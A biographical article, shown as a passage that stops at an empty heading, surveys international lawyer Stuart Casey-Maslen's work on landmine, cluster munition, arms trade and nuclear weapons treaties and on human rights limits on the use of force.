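# Stuart Casey-Maslen: a career in weapons, disarmament and human rights law

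## From the landmine treaty to mine action research, 1996 to 2010

Stuart Casey-Maslen is an international lawyer who works on the treaties that ban or restrict weapons and on the rules for using force against people, in war and outside it. According to *Stuart Casey-Maslen*, a 2026 profile page from the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, he is senior researcher and head of scientific projects there and a visiting professor at the University of Johannesburg. The Academy is a joint centre of the Graduate Institute and the University of Geneva.

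His work covers three bodies of law. International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict fight and protects people caught up in it. International human rights law covers what states owe to individuals in peace and war, including respect for their right not to be arbitrarily killed, so it applies to shootings by police as well as by soldiers. Disarmament law consists of treaty rules against making, holding, transferring or using particular weapons, often with a duty to destroy them. All three can apply to landmines. IHL limits where and how a commander may lay them, disarmament law can forbid the state to stockpile them, and human rights law obliges the state to protect the lives of people who farm nearby, in peace and war.

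Casey-Maslen's early work can be found under the name Stuart Maslen. The VIAF library record *Casey-Maslen, Stuart* links the two names. The University of Pretoria, where he has taught, lists degrees from Bristol, Essex, Cranfield and Tilburg: a first degree in law, a master's in international human rights law, a master's in forensic ballistics and a doctorate. His Tilburg thesis, *A View from the Vanishing Point* (2000), deals with anti-personnel mines on the battlefield under international humanitarian law. When he received the doctorate in November 2000, a treaty banning those mines was already in force. He had been present when states negotiated it.

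### A weak protocol and a fast treaty

Casey-Maslen has worked since 1993 in mine action, which aims to reduce the harm from landmines and unexploded ordnance through clearance, risk education, help for victims, stockpile destruction and advocacy. He also wrote early on about child soldiers and children's rights in armed conflict, according to the author note to *Anti-Personnel Mines Under Humanitarian Law*. According to the author note to his *The use of nuclear weapons and human rights*, he attended the 1996 landmine talks for UNICEF, the 1997 Oslo negotiations for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the 2008 talks on cluster munitions for the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid.

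The 1996 talks revised Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates weapons such as mines and booby-traps. Under the amended protocol, anti-personnel mines had to be detectable, those scattered from a distance had to destroy or deactivate themselves reliably, and whoever laid mines had to remove them when hostilities ended. But states could still make, keep and use anti-personnel mines. The protocol also defined these as mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and the ICRC feared that a government could claim some other primary purpose for what was plainly an anti-personnel mine.

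More than 40 states already wanted a total ban. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes what happened next. Casey-Maslen was then a legal adviser at the ICRC, Peter Herby coordinated its Mines-Arms Unit, and both belonged to its delegation at Oslo. The article is an insiders' account and presents the ICRC's proposals favourably.

Canada invited the states that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, told the governments present to come back before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty. They had not expected this, and only about 50 of them had publicly backed a comprehensive ban. Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. States met in Vienna to discuss the text and then in Bonn, where 121 countries argued over verification. Some wanted the inspection system of a disarmament agreement,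 while others, closer to the ICRC's position, thought a clear norm mattered more. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 of the 156 states attending signed a declaration supporting the ban. The final negotiation took place in Oslo that September.

Only states that had supported the Brussels declaration could vote at Oslo, and a two-thirds majority could settle a question if consensus failed. The ICRC attended as an observer. The United States asked for exceptions for Korea, for anti-personnel mines packaged inside mixed weapons systems, and for mines that a state party hosted but did not own. It got none of them, whereas under the CCW's practice of consensus a single delegation could have blocked agreement. Maslen and Herby therefore called the process a return to the older way of making humanitarian law. In a later post for Oxford University Press's blog, Casey-Maslen went further and suggested that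 disarmament negotiated inside the UN may be the exception.

The obvious drawback of a treaty written by willing states is that it binds only them. In Brussels, Australia worried about a "permanent partial solution". The ICRC answered that no major instrument of humanitarian law had won universal adherence at the outset. It cited the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which most states observed even though two major powers had voted against it. Some 120 governments signed the mine treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's challenge.

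### What a state takes on when it joins

Casey-Maslen later wrote *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (2010), an introductory note for the UN's Audiovisual Library of International Law. Together, the note and the 1998 article set out the duties under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, or Ottawa treaty.

A state that joins the treaty promises never, under any circumstances, to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The ban covers any mine designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person and to incapacitate, injure or kill. It does not cover an anti-vehicle mine merely because it has an anti-handling device, which sets the mine off when a person tampers with it. Delegates at Oslo argued over how sensitive such a device could be. Some held that if an innocent touch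 would set off the mine, it counted as an anti-personnel mine.

Within 180 days the state must send the UN Secretary-General a detailed report on its mines and its plans for them. Within four years it must destroy its stockpile, apart from "the minimum number absolutely necessary" for training and research in detection, clearance and destruction. Within ten years it must clear every mined area under its jurisdiction or control, and until then it must mark, monitor and fence those areas to keep civilians out. A badly affected state can ask the other parties for up to ten more years at a time. States "in a position to do so" must help others with clearance, destruction and the care of victims. Each party must pass whatever laws it needs to prevent and punish violations.

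States may not attach reservations to the landmine treaty. A state may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when that period ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

Several of these terms moved a long way during the drafting, and not all in the same direction:

| | First Austrian draft, late 1996 | Second draft, March 1997 | Treaty, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
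| Definition | kept the word "primarily" | dropped it | dropped it |
| Stockpiles | destroy in 1 year, with 1 more on request | 3 years | 4 years |
| Mined land | clear in 5 years, with 2 more on request | 10 years for minefields, no deadline elsewhere | 10 years for all mined areas, with extensions |
| Enforcement | universal jurisdiction over wilful acts causing death or serious injury | national measures, including penal sanctions | much as in the second draft |

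Universal jurisdiction would have let any party try an offender, wherever the act took place. At Oslo, Switzerland proposed a narrower rule requiring states to prosecute their own nationals, but that failed too. Maslen and Herby regretted this outcome and suspected that it was partly because many negotiators had a disarmament background.

The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. The UN note misprints the year as 2009. The correct year appears in Casey-Maslen's 2007 guide for the demining centre in Geneva and in Pham (2006), *Book Review*, a review of his commentary on the treaty.

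In 1998 Maslen and Herby had left a full commentary on the treaty to "a later date". Casey-Maslen first edited a collection with the ICRC lawyer Louis Maresca, *The Banning of Anti-Personnel Landmines*, on the organisation's legal contribution to the ban. He then wrote the commentary himself, and Oxford University Press published it as *Commentaries on Arms Control Treaties, Vol. 1* in 2004, with a second edition in 2005. It interprets the treaty article by article, reprints the successive drafts, and assesses how useful anti-personnel mines are to armies. Readers needed the drafting history because parties already disagreed about what some core provisions meant. He published a new commentary on the treaty in 2023.

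### Whether the money was working

Governments pledged $500 million for mine action at the 1997 signing. Casey-Maslen examined what such spending had achieved in *Mine Action After Diana*, which Pluto Press published in 2004 with the Diana, Princess of Wales Memorial Fund and Landmine Action. Suri (2004), in *Pitfalls On the Path to Clear Landmines*, reported his main criticisms: the choice of which land to clear had at times been "unacceptably poor", missing the minefields that hurt civilians most; foreign experts had passed on too few of their skills to local staff; and victims had received far too little help. Two of the book's publishers were campaigning for more and better-directed mine action, but Casey-Maslen made much the same criticisms in a more technical setting a year later.

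The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) supports clearance programmes and the landmine treaty's implementation. Casey-Maslen was a consultant to it from 1999, according to the "Notes on the authors" in the GICHD's *Mine Action* (2005), to which he contributed in a personal capacity. He alone wrote the chapter on stockpile destruction, and he wrote the chapter on victim assistance with Rachael Mann, who had worked for the demining charity HALO Trust.

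Mann and Maslen found that the world had made "relatively little headway" in helping victims. They cited an estimate of 15,000 to 20,000 new casualties a year, against the 24,000 to 26,000 commonly quoted in the early to mid-1990s, and thought this a meagre fall for well over a billion dollars. But they cautioned that the older figure was a shaky extrapolation from one Afghan hospital's data, at a time when refugees were returning in large numbers.

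A ten-year-old who loses a leg to a landmine will need about 25 artificial limbs over a lifetime, at $125 each. One estimate put the cost of full assistance at $9,820 per survivor per year for ten years. With perhaps 300,000 survivors alive, that comes to nearly $3 billion a year, though the chapter treats this figure as highly speculative. Identifiable spending on victim assistance in 2001 was $28.7 million, or 11.6 per cent of mine action funding. Survivors also needed more than medical care. In Cambodia, 80 per cent of victims had an artificial limb or access to rehabilitation, but only 20 per cent were in a satisfactory economic situation.

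The chapter also discusses a dispute over the word "victim", which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines had sometimes applied to whole communities that suffer loss because of mines. Mann and Maslen accepted that this might help advocacy but thought it could weaken both the call for assistance and the legal duty, which they read as covering the individuals whom mines injure. Fairness was also at issue, since the World Health Organization and the ICRC held that aid should not favour mine victims over other wounded people. But a UN programme in northern Iraq had found that singling out mine survivors produced services that could help everyone with impaired mobility. Mann and Maslen leaned towards having mine action bodies coordinate, collect data and raise money, while health and social services provided most of the treatment.

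According to the stockpile chapter, 69 countries destroyed some 52 million anti-personnel mines from 1992 to 2002. Every state whose four-year deadline fell on 1 March 2003 appeared to have met it except Djibouti, which was two days late. Turkmenistan reported that it had finished but kept 69,200 mines "for training". Casey-Maslen argued that a party must apply the training exception in good faith, and that parties had widely understood it to allow hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands.

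He was just as strict about foreign stocks. Norway had told the United States to remove the mines it stored on Norwegian soil. In his view, Norway had jurisdiction and control over the mines and should have destroyed them, since the treaty permits transfer for destruction but not simple removal. No other party objected to what Norway did. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom maintained that American mines on their territory were outside their jurisdiction or control, so his reading was stricter than state practice.

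Together, the two chapters suggest that the form of a duty matters. Stockpile destruction has a fixed deadline with no extension, and parties mostly met it, though Casey-Maslen reported in his UN note that four had missed theirs since 2004, and three were still in breach at the end of 2009. Victim assistance has no deadline and falls on states "in a position to do so", after the Oslo conference declined to put it among the treaty's basic obligations. But blowing up a warehouse of mines, at $2 to $4 apiece, is also far easier than caring for an amputee for decades.

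The treaty's larger limit was its membership, since states outside it held about 190 million of the roughly 200 million mines left in stockpiles, including an estimated 110 million in China and 50 million in Russia. In the 2010 note he wrote that the major powers outside the treaty were respecting many of its provisions, though in 2005 he had pointed out that Russia was still using landmines in Chechnya. The 2005 chapter nevertheless concluded that the path to eliminating anti-personnel mines "appears irreversible", a judgement that looks less safe now that several states have moved to leave the treaty.

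He also drafted the centre's general handbook, *A Guide to Mine Action and Explosive Remnants of War* (2007), then in its third edition. Its fourteen chapters were written for diplomats, donors and lawyers as much as for people in the field, and the centre distributed it free in five languages. The guide advises managers not just to count cleared land or safety lessons, but to find out whether people go on to farm the land and behave more safely, and whether their lives improve.

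### Cluster munitions and the monitoring reports

A cluster munition scatters smaller explosives over a target, and those that fail to detonate can lie in the ground like mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans all such weapons for its parties. Casey-Maslen, who attended the conference there for Norwegian People's Aid, has noted that the process closely followed the landmine one: a single state started it, a core group promoted it, and a diplomatic conference outside the UN adopted the text.

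This time the commentary came quickly. Casey-Maslen edited it with Gro Nystuen, a law professor at the University of Oslo, and the Geneva Academy hosted three meetings where government and non-governmental experts who had taken part in the negotiations reviewed drafts. The editors presented it to states in Vientiane in November 2010, three months after the treaty took effect, according to the Graduate Institute's *Cluster Munitions* (2011). Much of its practical interest lies in interoperability, meaning what a party's soldiers may do alongside an ally that has not joined the treaty. The same problem had arisen with landmines, when Canada declared that merely serving in a UN operation with a state that used them would not count as assistance. Casey-Maslen wrote the commentary's chapter *Article 1. General obligations and scope of application* (2010) with Virgil Wiebe and Declan Smyth.

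In these years he also edited, for Norwegian People's Aid, the mine action coverage of Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. He had taken many of the figures in his 2005 chapters from the report. Mine Action Review, a research project with a Norwegian People's Aid address, lists him as its editor under the name Stuart Maslen but gives no start date. Its researchers use interviews, field missions and states' own treaty reports to score national clearance programmes on eight criteria, to check whether governments are clearing their land as the two treaties require.

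## Head of research at the Geneva Academy, to 2016

The Geneva Academy teaches and researches IHL and human rights law. Andrew Clapham, a human rights lawyer at the Graduate Institute, directed it from 2008 to 2014, and Casey-Maslen was its head of research for at least part of that time. Casey-Maslen signed an Oxford University Press blog post as head of research, apparently in early 2013, and still held the position in January 2014. His start and end dates are unconfirmed. He was already doing research for the Academy before 2011, and it was still publishing his work in November 2016.

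### Talking to armed groups

Casey-Maslen and his Academy colleague Annyssa Bellal studied what might persuade armed groups to follow international humanitarian law. The law binds these groups once they are party to a conflict, but they cannot join the Geneva Conventions, and their commanders did not help write the rules and may see little reason to follow them. The two published a summary of the project, the Geneva Academy's *Rules of Engagement*, in October 2011. According to the report, they spent three years on the project and took views from academics, governments, international and non-governmental organisations, and armed groups.

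Its ten "policy rules" call for more systematic dialogue with armed groups and a clearer account of the law that applies to them. Bellal and Casey-Maslen also suggested a model international code of conduct for such groups. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Rebels with a cause?* adds that the two wanted more discussion with groups about the targets of their attacks. Aid agencies often have to talk to armed groups to reach people in need, but those talks can leave out how the group treats civilians. In his 2010 report on protecting civilians, the UN Secretary-General drew on the research to explain what might lead armed groups to respect the law.

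Governments often object that dialogue gives rebels legitimacy, but Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions provides that applying its rules does not change the parties' legal status. People who take part in such dialogue still face legal risk. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made it a crime to train listed terrorist groups, even in using international law to settle disputes peacefully.

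Interviews can also establish only so much, since a group's stated rules are weak evidence of how its fighters behave. Casey-Maslen went on to work with Marina Mattirolo and Alice Priddy, studying how more than 30 armed groups reacted to norms on protecting civilians. The project ended in 2015, according to the Geneva Academy's *Armed Non-State Actors and the Protection of Civilians*.

### Deciding what counts as an armed conflict

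All of this law on armed groups depends on there being an armed conflict. The Geneva Conventions do not define the term, and the ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* treats the omission as deliberate. The facts determine whether IHL applies, even if no one has declared or recognised a war.

In December 2013, the Academy launched *The War Report: 2012*, edited by Casey-Maslen. The Academy had already been classifying conflicts for five years on its website, RULAC, which takes its test for armed conflict from a 1995 decision of the Yugoslavia tribunal in the case of Duško Tadić. Under that test, any resort to armed force between states is an international armed conflict, however slight the fighting. A non-international conflict requires violence above a certain intensity and at least one armed group organised enough to be a party.

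Mexico was the most controversial case. In *Were there armed conflicts in Mexico in 2012?*, Casey-Maslen (2014) explained why the editors had found three non-international conflicts there. Armed violence, mainly among the Sinaloa cartel, the Zetas and the state, had killed more than 9,500 people that year, including over 400 soldiers and police. In one battle lasting hours, the security forces came under fire from rocket and grenade launchers. The cartels were fighting for money, but IHL does not require a party to have a political aim.

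Mexico, Turkey and Thailand all denied that there were armed conflicts on their territory. In the Graduate Institute's *New War Report Promotes Accountability for International Crimes in Armed Conflicts* (2013), Clapham answered that classification is "an objective legal test" and not a decision for governments or even the UN Security Council. Casey-Maslen was concerned with trials, because a court can convict someone of a war crime only if there was an armed conflict. But the same finding also loosens the rules on killing. He wrote that nobody should make the classification lightly, because soldiers in an armed conflict may use weapons and tactics that would almost always be unlawful in police work. A government that denies a conflict may be avoiding scrutiny, but at least on paper it is also holding its forces to the stricter rules for police.

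Published totals for the number of armed conflicts in 2012 differ. The University of Oxford's *New Initiative on the Legal Analysis of Armed Conflicts* (2013) gives 37, while the Graduate Institute and Casey-Maslen's post give 38. The Graduate Institute's breakdown lists one conflict between states, nine military occupations and 27 non-international conflicts, which add up to 37. The extra one may be the confrontation between the United States and Pakistan, which the editors discussed but did not formally classify. Casey-Maslen's post lists 29 non-international conflicts. The death toll of at least 95,000 people, some 55,000 of them in Syria, is a firmer guide to scale. Almost 35,000 of the casualties came from indiscriminate use of weapons in populated areas, and more than nine in ten of these were probably civilians.

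Casey-Maslen also edited the report for 2013, published in November 2014. Bellal took over for the next edition.

### Human rights law as a limit on weapons

Casey-Maslen edited *Weapons Under International Human Rights Law* (2014) and wrote several of its chapters. The book starts from the rights of the person a weapon is used against. Under IHL, the two basic tests are whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature and whether it causes injury beyond what any military purpose needs. If a weapon passes both and no treaty bans it, the remaining questions are mostly about targets. The hardback came out in January 2014 and the paperback in 2015, which is the date some lists give for the book.

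The synopsis that the Oxford Martin School printed for a launch event describes human rights law as an "overarching international legal framework" for judging the use and supply of any weapon. On this view, human rights law includes the rules of IHL and disarmament law, and also applies where IHL does not. The chapters in *Weapons under International Human Rights Law* therefore cover policing, prisons, counterpiracy and peace operations as well as war. Others deal with arms transfers, the effect of arms purchases on economic and social rights, and reparations for victims.

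The idea is clearest in law enforcement, meaning the use of force by police or other state agents outside the conduct of hostilities. Casey-Maslen wrote the chapters on firearms and crowd control. The main standards are in the UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms and in the case law of human rights courts, and they amount to three requirements.

Necessity means that officers may use force only for a legitimate purpose, only if gentler means will not work, and only as much as the purpose requires. Once a suspect is in handcuffs, force is no longer necessary and must stop.

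Proportionality limits force even when it is otherwise necessary. Shooting a fleeing shoplifter may be the only way to catch him, but it is unlawful because the harm far outweighs the value of the arrest. Under the Basic Principles, police may shoot with intent to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. The word has a different meaning in IHL, where it concerns incidental harm to civilians from an attack on a military target, and enemy soldiers' lives are not part of the calculation.

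Precaution requires the state to plan operations, and to train and equip its officers, in ways that make lethal force less likely. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the shooting of three IRA members by British soldiers in Gibraltar. The soldiers honestly believed that the three were about to detonate a bomb, and the court did not fault them for firing. But it found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, because the authorities had planned and controlled the operation badly. They could have stopped the suspects at the border, and they had presented mistaken intelligence to the soldiers as fact.

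Tear gas is an example of how the bodies of law interact. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare", but allows them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. A government may therefore use tear gas on its own citizens but not on enemy troops, which looks perverse. One reason for the rule is to prevent escalation, since soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot tell whether it is tear gas or nerve agent, and may reply with something worse. Armies have also used irritants to drive people out of shelter and into gunfire.

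The convention does not settle how police may use the gas, so the three requirements govern that use. If a crowd is peaceful, or would leave if told to, there may be no need for gas. The amount must be proportionate to the threat, and gas that is only unpleasant in an open square can kill in a locked cell. As a precaution, officers should warn people and leave them a way out. How police launch the gas also matters. In *Abdullah Yaşa v Turkey* (2013), a tear gas canister had struck a 13-year-old boy in the face. The European Court held that firing canisters directly at people was not proper police conduct and that Turkey had subjected him to inhuman treatment. An army in occupied territory may have to apply both sets of rules on the same day, since it can use tear gas on rioters but not on enemy fighters.

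Many military lawyers accept all this for policing but object to extending it to war. They argue that IHL was made for armed conflict and that, under the principle of *lex specialis*, the more specific law displaces the more general one. A soldier, they say, could not fight if required to try to arrest every enemy before shooting. The International Court of Justice partly supported them in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, holding that the right not to be arbitrarily killed continues in wartime but that IHL determines which killings are arbitrary. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the court added that some matters fall under IHL alone, some under human rights law alone, and some under both. A year later it found that Uganda had violated both bodies of law in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

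Later scholars, among them Marko Milanovic, have argued that *lex specialis* is at most a way to settle a conflict between two particular rules, and cannot displace a whole body of law. That argument is persuasive, but it does not fully establish Casey-Maslen's thesis. If IHL decides which killings in battle are arbitrary, it provides most of the content of the human rights rule. Treating human rights law as an "overarching" framework therefore changes little about how a rifle may be used on a front line. It matters far more at a checkpoint or in a prison, and after the shooting, when relatives want an investigation and compensation.

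The book also received academic notice: UNSW's *Select Publications* lists a 2018 review of it.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The human rights approach also applies to arms sellers. Casey-Maslen gave Switzerland's delegation legal advice during the negotiations for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which covers exports of conventional arms, from tanks and warships to pistols. The treaty requires a government to check what the buyer is likely to do, but it does not ban any weapon. Its main rules are in Articles 6 and 7.

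Article 6 contains the absolute prohibitions. A state may not authorise a transfer that would breach a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations. It also may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks on civilians.

If Article 6 does not forbid an export, the state must assess under Article 7 whether the arms would contribute to or undermine peace and security. It must also assess whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL or human rights law, or an act of terrorism or organised crime, and take into account the risk of gender-based violence. The state then considers measures that would reduce the danger, such as guarantees from the buyer. It must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

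When a police force with a record of shooting demonstrators wants to buy rifles and there is no armed conflict, international humanitarian law does not apply. The exporter has to assess whether the force's use of firearms meets the principles of necessity, proportionality and precaution.

Each exporter judges its own sales, and the treaty's key words are vague. "Overriding" could mean that a risk is merely serious, or that it outweighs any good the export might do. When it joined the treaty, Switzerland declared that it would refuse an export if harm was more likely than not, even after safeguards. Liechtenstein made the same declaration, but neither declaration binds other governments to that reading. In a 2015 opinion for Amnesty International, Clapham and other lawyers concluded that Britain was breaking the law by selling arms to Saudi Arabia during the Saudi bombing of Yemen. The British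 government disagreed and continued the sales.

Clapham, Casey-Maslen, Gilles Giacca and Sarah Parker published *The Arms Trade Treaty: A Commentary* with Oxford University Press in June 2016. VIAF lists texts on Articles 6 and 7 among Casey-Maslen's works. The Geneva Academy has announced a second edition for late 2026, but its publication was unconfirmed as of early December.

The treaty's adoption also tested a view Casey-Maslen had set out on the Oxford University Press blog. He argued that states had traditionally made weapons treaties on their own initiative, as they did in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and again with the landmine ban. He doubted that the UN's 193 members would ever agree by consensus to restrict anything militarily useful, and expected future treaties to come from outside the UN unless states could weaken what he called the "tyrannical consensus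 'rule'". He saw the UN Human Rights Council as one possible forum for restricting weapons used outside armed conflict.

Events supported his complaint about consensus more than his forecast about the UN. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at the final negotiating conference in March 2013. Its supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, and it passed on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. States also adopted the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons by a vote at a UN conference.

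### Nuclear weapons

Casey-Maslen edited *Nuclear Weapons under International Law* (2014) with Annie Golden Bersagel and Gro Nystuen, who was also his co-editor on the cluster munitions commentary. He has written about how the rules on hostilities apply to nuclear weapons and about their use as a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to force an enemy to obey the law again. He has also examined when their use would amount to genocide, a crime against humanity or a war crime, and what remedy the victims would have.

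The International Court of Justice had left these questions open in 1996. It found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate IHL, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the court adopted this finding on the president's casting vote.

In *The use of nuclear weapons and human rights*, an article for the ICRC's journal, Casey-Maslen applied human rights law to the same subject. Under the court's reasoning, IHL would still determine whether a strike that killed people during hostilities was lawful. Human rights law has more to add about people who fall ill years later, or who live under the fallout in a country that was never at war, and about what the responsible state owes them. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on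 civil and political rights, went further than the court by declaring the threat or use of nuclear weapons incompatible with respect for the right to life. The committee's interpretations carry weight but do not bind states, and nuclear-armed governments had objected to the passage in draft.

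## Pretoria and the legal reference books, 2016 to 2025

Casey-Maslen became an honorary professor at the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights in about 2016. The Centre's *Annual Report 2016* lists him among its honorary professors, as "Dr Stuart Maslen-Casey" of the Geneva Academy, but the *Annual Report 2015* does not. By December 2023 the university called him an extraordinary professor, though biographies elsewhere still used the older title.

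According to the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, his subjects at Pretoria were the law of armed conflict, human rights, counterterrorism, disarmament and *jus ad bellum*, the law on when one state may use force against another. In 2024 he was due to teach public international law on the Centre's master's programme in human rights and democratisation in Africa. He also gave courses in Paris and Stockholm and co-supervised doctorates on children in armed groups and on torture in Nigeria.

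He seems to have moved to the University of Johannesburg as a visiting professor in the second half of 2024. *The Outlook for International Counterterrorism Law* (2024), a chapter that Cambridge University Press put online on 31 August, still lists his affiliation as Pretoria, but the title page of his next book, which has library data from 25 November, lists Johannesburg. The exact date is unconfirmed because printed affiliations are often out of date.

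His main collaborator at Pretoria was Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer who had directed the Centre and then been dean of law. From 2010 to 2016 Heyns was the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who investigates and reports on unlawful killings. He then sat on the UN Human Rights Committee until 2020. The two met in February 2014, when Heyns called a group of lawyers to Geneva to discuss police use of force. Casey-Maslen described their work in a chapter of *A life interrupted* (2022), the open-access volume that Frans Viljoen, Charles Fombad and colleagues edited after Heyns died in March 2021. The chapter is a tribute and gives Heyns most of the credit.

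### The nuclear ban treaty

Casey-Maslen was legal adviser to Austria when states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in June and July 2017, according to the author note Abbey's prints with his commentary. Austria had also circulated the first draft of the landmine ban twenty years earlier, and the two treaties have much the same structure.

A party undertakes never to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It may not let another state station them on its territory, or assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons before joining, or it can join first, but must then take them off operational status at once and destroy them by an agreed deadline.

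Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, states must care for victims of nuclear use and testing who are under their jurisdiction. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, both members, must therefore help people harmed by Soviet, British and American tests. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, none of which has nuclear weapons.

Casey-Maslen (2019), in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, explains article by article how each provision came about and what it means for a state that joins. According to the publisher's description at the bookseller Akademika, he pays particular attention to assistance, to the meaning of "threaten to use", and to whether a NATO member can lawfully become a party. These issues are connected because NATO relies on nuclear deterrence, which works only if an enemy believes that the weapons might be used. The treaty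 does not forbid an alliance with a nuclear-armed state as such, but a NATO country that joined could no longer encourage its allies to keep or use nuclear weapons on its behalf, and any country hosting American nuclear bombs would have to have them removed. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the negotiations, cast the single vote against the text.

In *The status of nuclear deterrence under international law* (2020), Casey-Maslen accepted that general international law does not make nuclear deterrence illegal for states outside the treaty, but argued that the treaty was helping to delegitimise it. He also thought that artificial intelligence, cyber operations and better conventional weapons were making nuclear deterrents less effective and accidental use more likely. He cited the fighting between India and Pakistan in February 2019 as evidence that deterrence is frail, although the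 fighting stopped within days, which could also suggest that deterrence worked.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected the treaty on the day of its adoption. They said that it risked undermining the existing security system, and that joining it was incompatible with the deterrence that had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for 70 years. A more technical complaint concerned the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, five keep theirs for the time being, and all undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In April 2018 American officials called the new treaty a step backwards on verification and said it was inconsistent with the NPT practice of disarming through negotiated, verified steps.

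Casey-Maslen (2018) answered them in *Friend or Foe*, published on the blog Arms Control Law. He was then research and policy coordinator at the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, so he wrote as an advocate for a treaty he had helped to negotiate.

His reply on verification concerns two kinds of agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lets inspectors check that a state is not diverting declared nuclear material into weapons. An Additional Protocol gives them wider access to sites and records to look for undeclared activities. The Americans objected that the ban treaty does not require the protocol. Casey-Maslen pointed out that the NPT does not require it either, and that the ban treaty obliges parties to have a comprehensive agreement, which about a dozen NPT members still lacked. A state that gives up nuclear weapons must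 also accept safeguards that provide "credible assurance" that it has no undeclared material, and in his view this requires the protocol in practice.

A reader commenting under the post thought this too generous, writing that the "credible assurance" clause is much less specific than the protocol and that former nuclear powers would need something stronger than the protocol anyway. In his reply, Casey-Maslen shows that the ban treaty sets no lower standard than the NPT, but he does not fully answer the complaint that negotiators in 2017 settled for an inspection standard from the early 1970s when 132 states had already accepted a better one.

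He answered the other objection by pointing to the conduct of Russia and the United States, whose deep cuts since the 1980s had stalled and who were both modernising their arsenals. He called a new arms race "a clear violation" of the NPT's disarmament article, and cited the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 read that article as a duty to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. No court has yet held a nuclear power in breach of it. The Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan for failing to negotiate, but in 2016 the International Court found that it had no jurisdiction. His political point has held up better, because New START, the last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals, expired in February 2026.

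### What disarmament treaties have in common

*A Guide to International Disarmament Law* (Routledge, 2019), which Casey-Maslen wrote with Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), starts from the fact that states have never agreed on a definition of disarmament. It is not even settled whether the NPT is a disarmament treaty. The book uses a broad definition that includes destroying weapons, prohibiting or restricting their development, testing, production, stockpiling and transfer, and disarming fighters after a civil war.

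In an interview for the GCSP podcast *Taking Stock, Moving forward*, Casey-Maslen also described a narrower sense of disarmament law, in which a treaty bans acquiring and producing a weapon and, above all, requires states to destroy their stockpiles. The Arms Trade Treaty, which bans no weapon, is disarmament law only in the broad sense.

He and Vestner coined the term "global disarmament treaty" for a disarmament treaty that any state may join. The first was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1971. It did not expressly ban use, because a 1925 treaty already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war between states. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed, and Casey-Maslen regards it as the model for the later bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The guide has a chapter on each element these treaties have in common, and the Chemical Weapons Convention illustrates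 how most of them work.

The treaty prohibits all use of chemical weapons and any military preparation to use them but, unlike the nuclear treaty, does not expressly ban threats to use them. It bans development, which in effect rules out testing. Parties may not transfer chemical weapons to anyone, and must control exports of industrial chemicals that a buyer could turn into weapons. Each party had to declare its stockpile within 30 days of joining. The treaty set a deadline of 2007 for destroying declared stocks, with extensions to 2012 at the latest, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

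A party that suffers a chemical attack can ask the others for protective equipment and medical help, but the treaty contains little about survivors' later lives. Verification is its strongest part. A permanent organisation in The Hague inspects military sites and chemical plants, whereas the landmine treaty relies mainly on states' own reports. Even so, the organisation's investigators found that Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up the stocks it had declared, went on using sarin and chlorine. The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

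The guide's last chapter, on disarming fighters, fits this scheme least well. A militia member who hands in a rifle under a peace deal gives up a weapon that the national army may lawfully keep. The broad definition suits officials who run both kinds of programme, but the legal rules it covers have less in common.

### Arbitrary killing and the duties that follow

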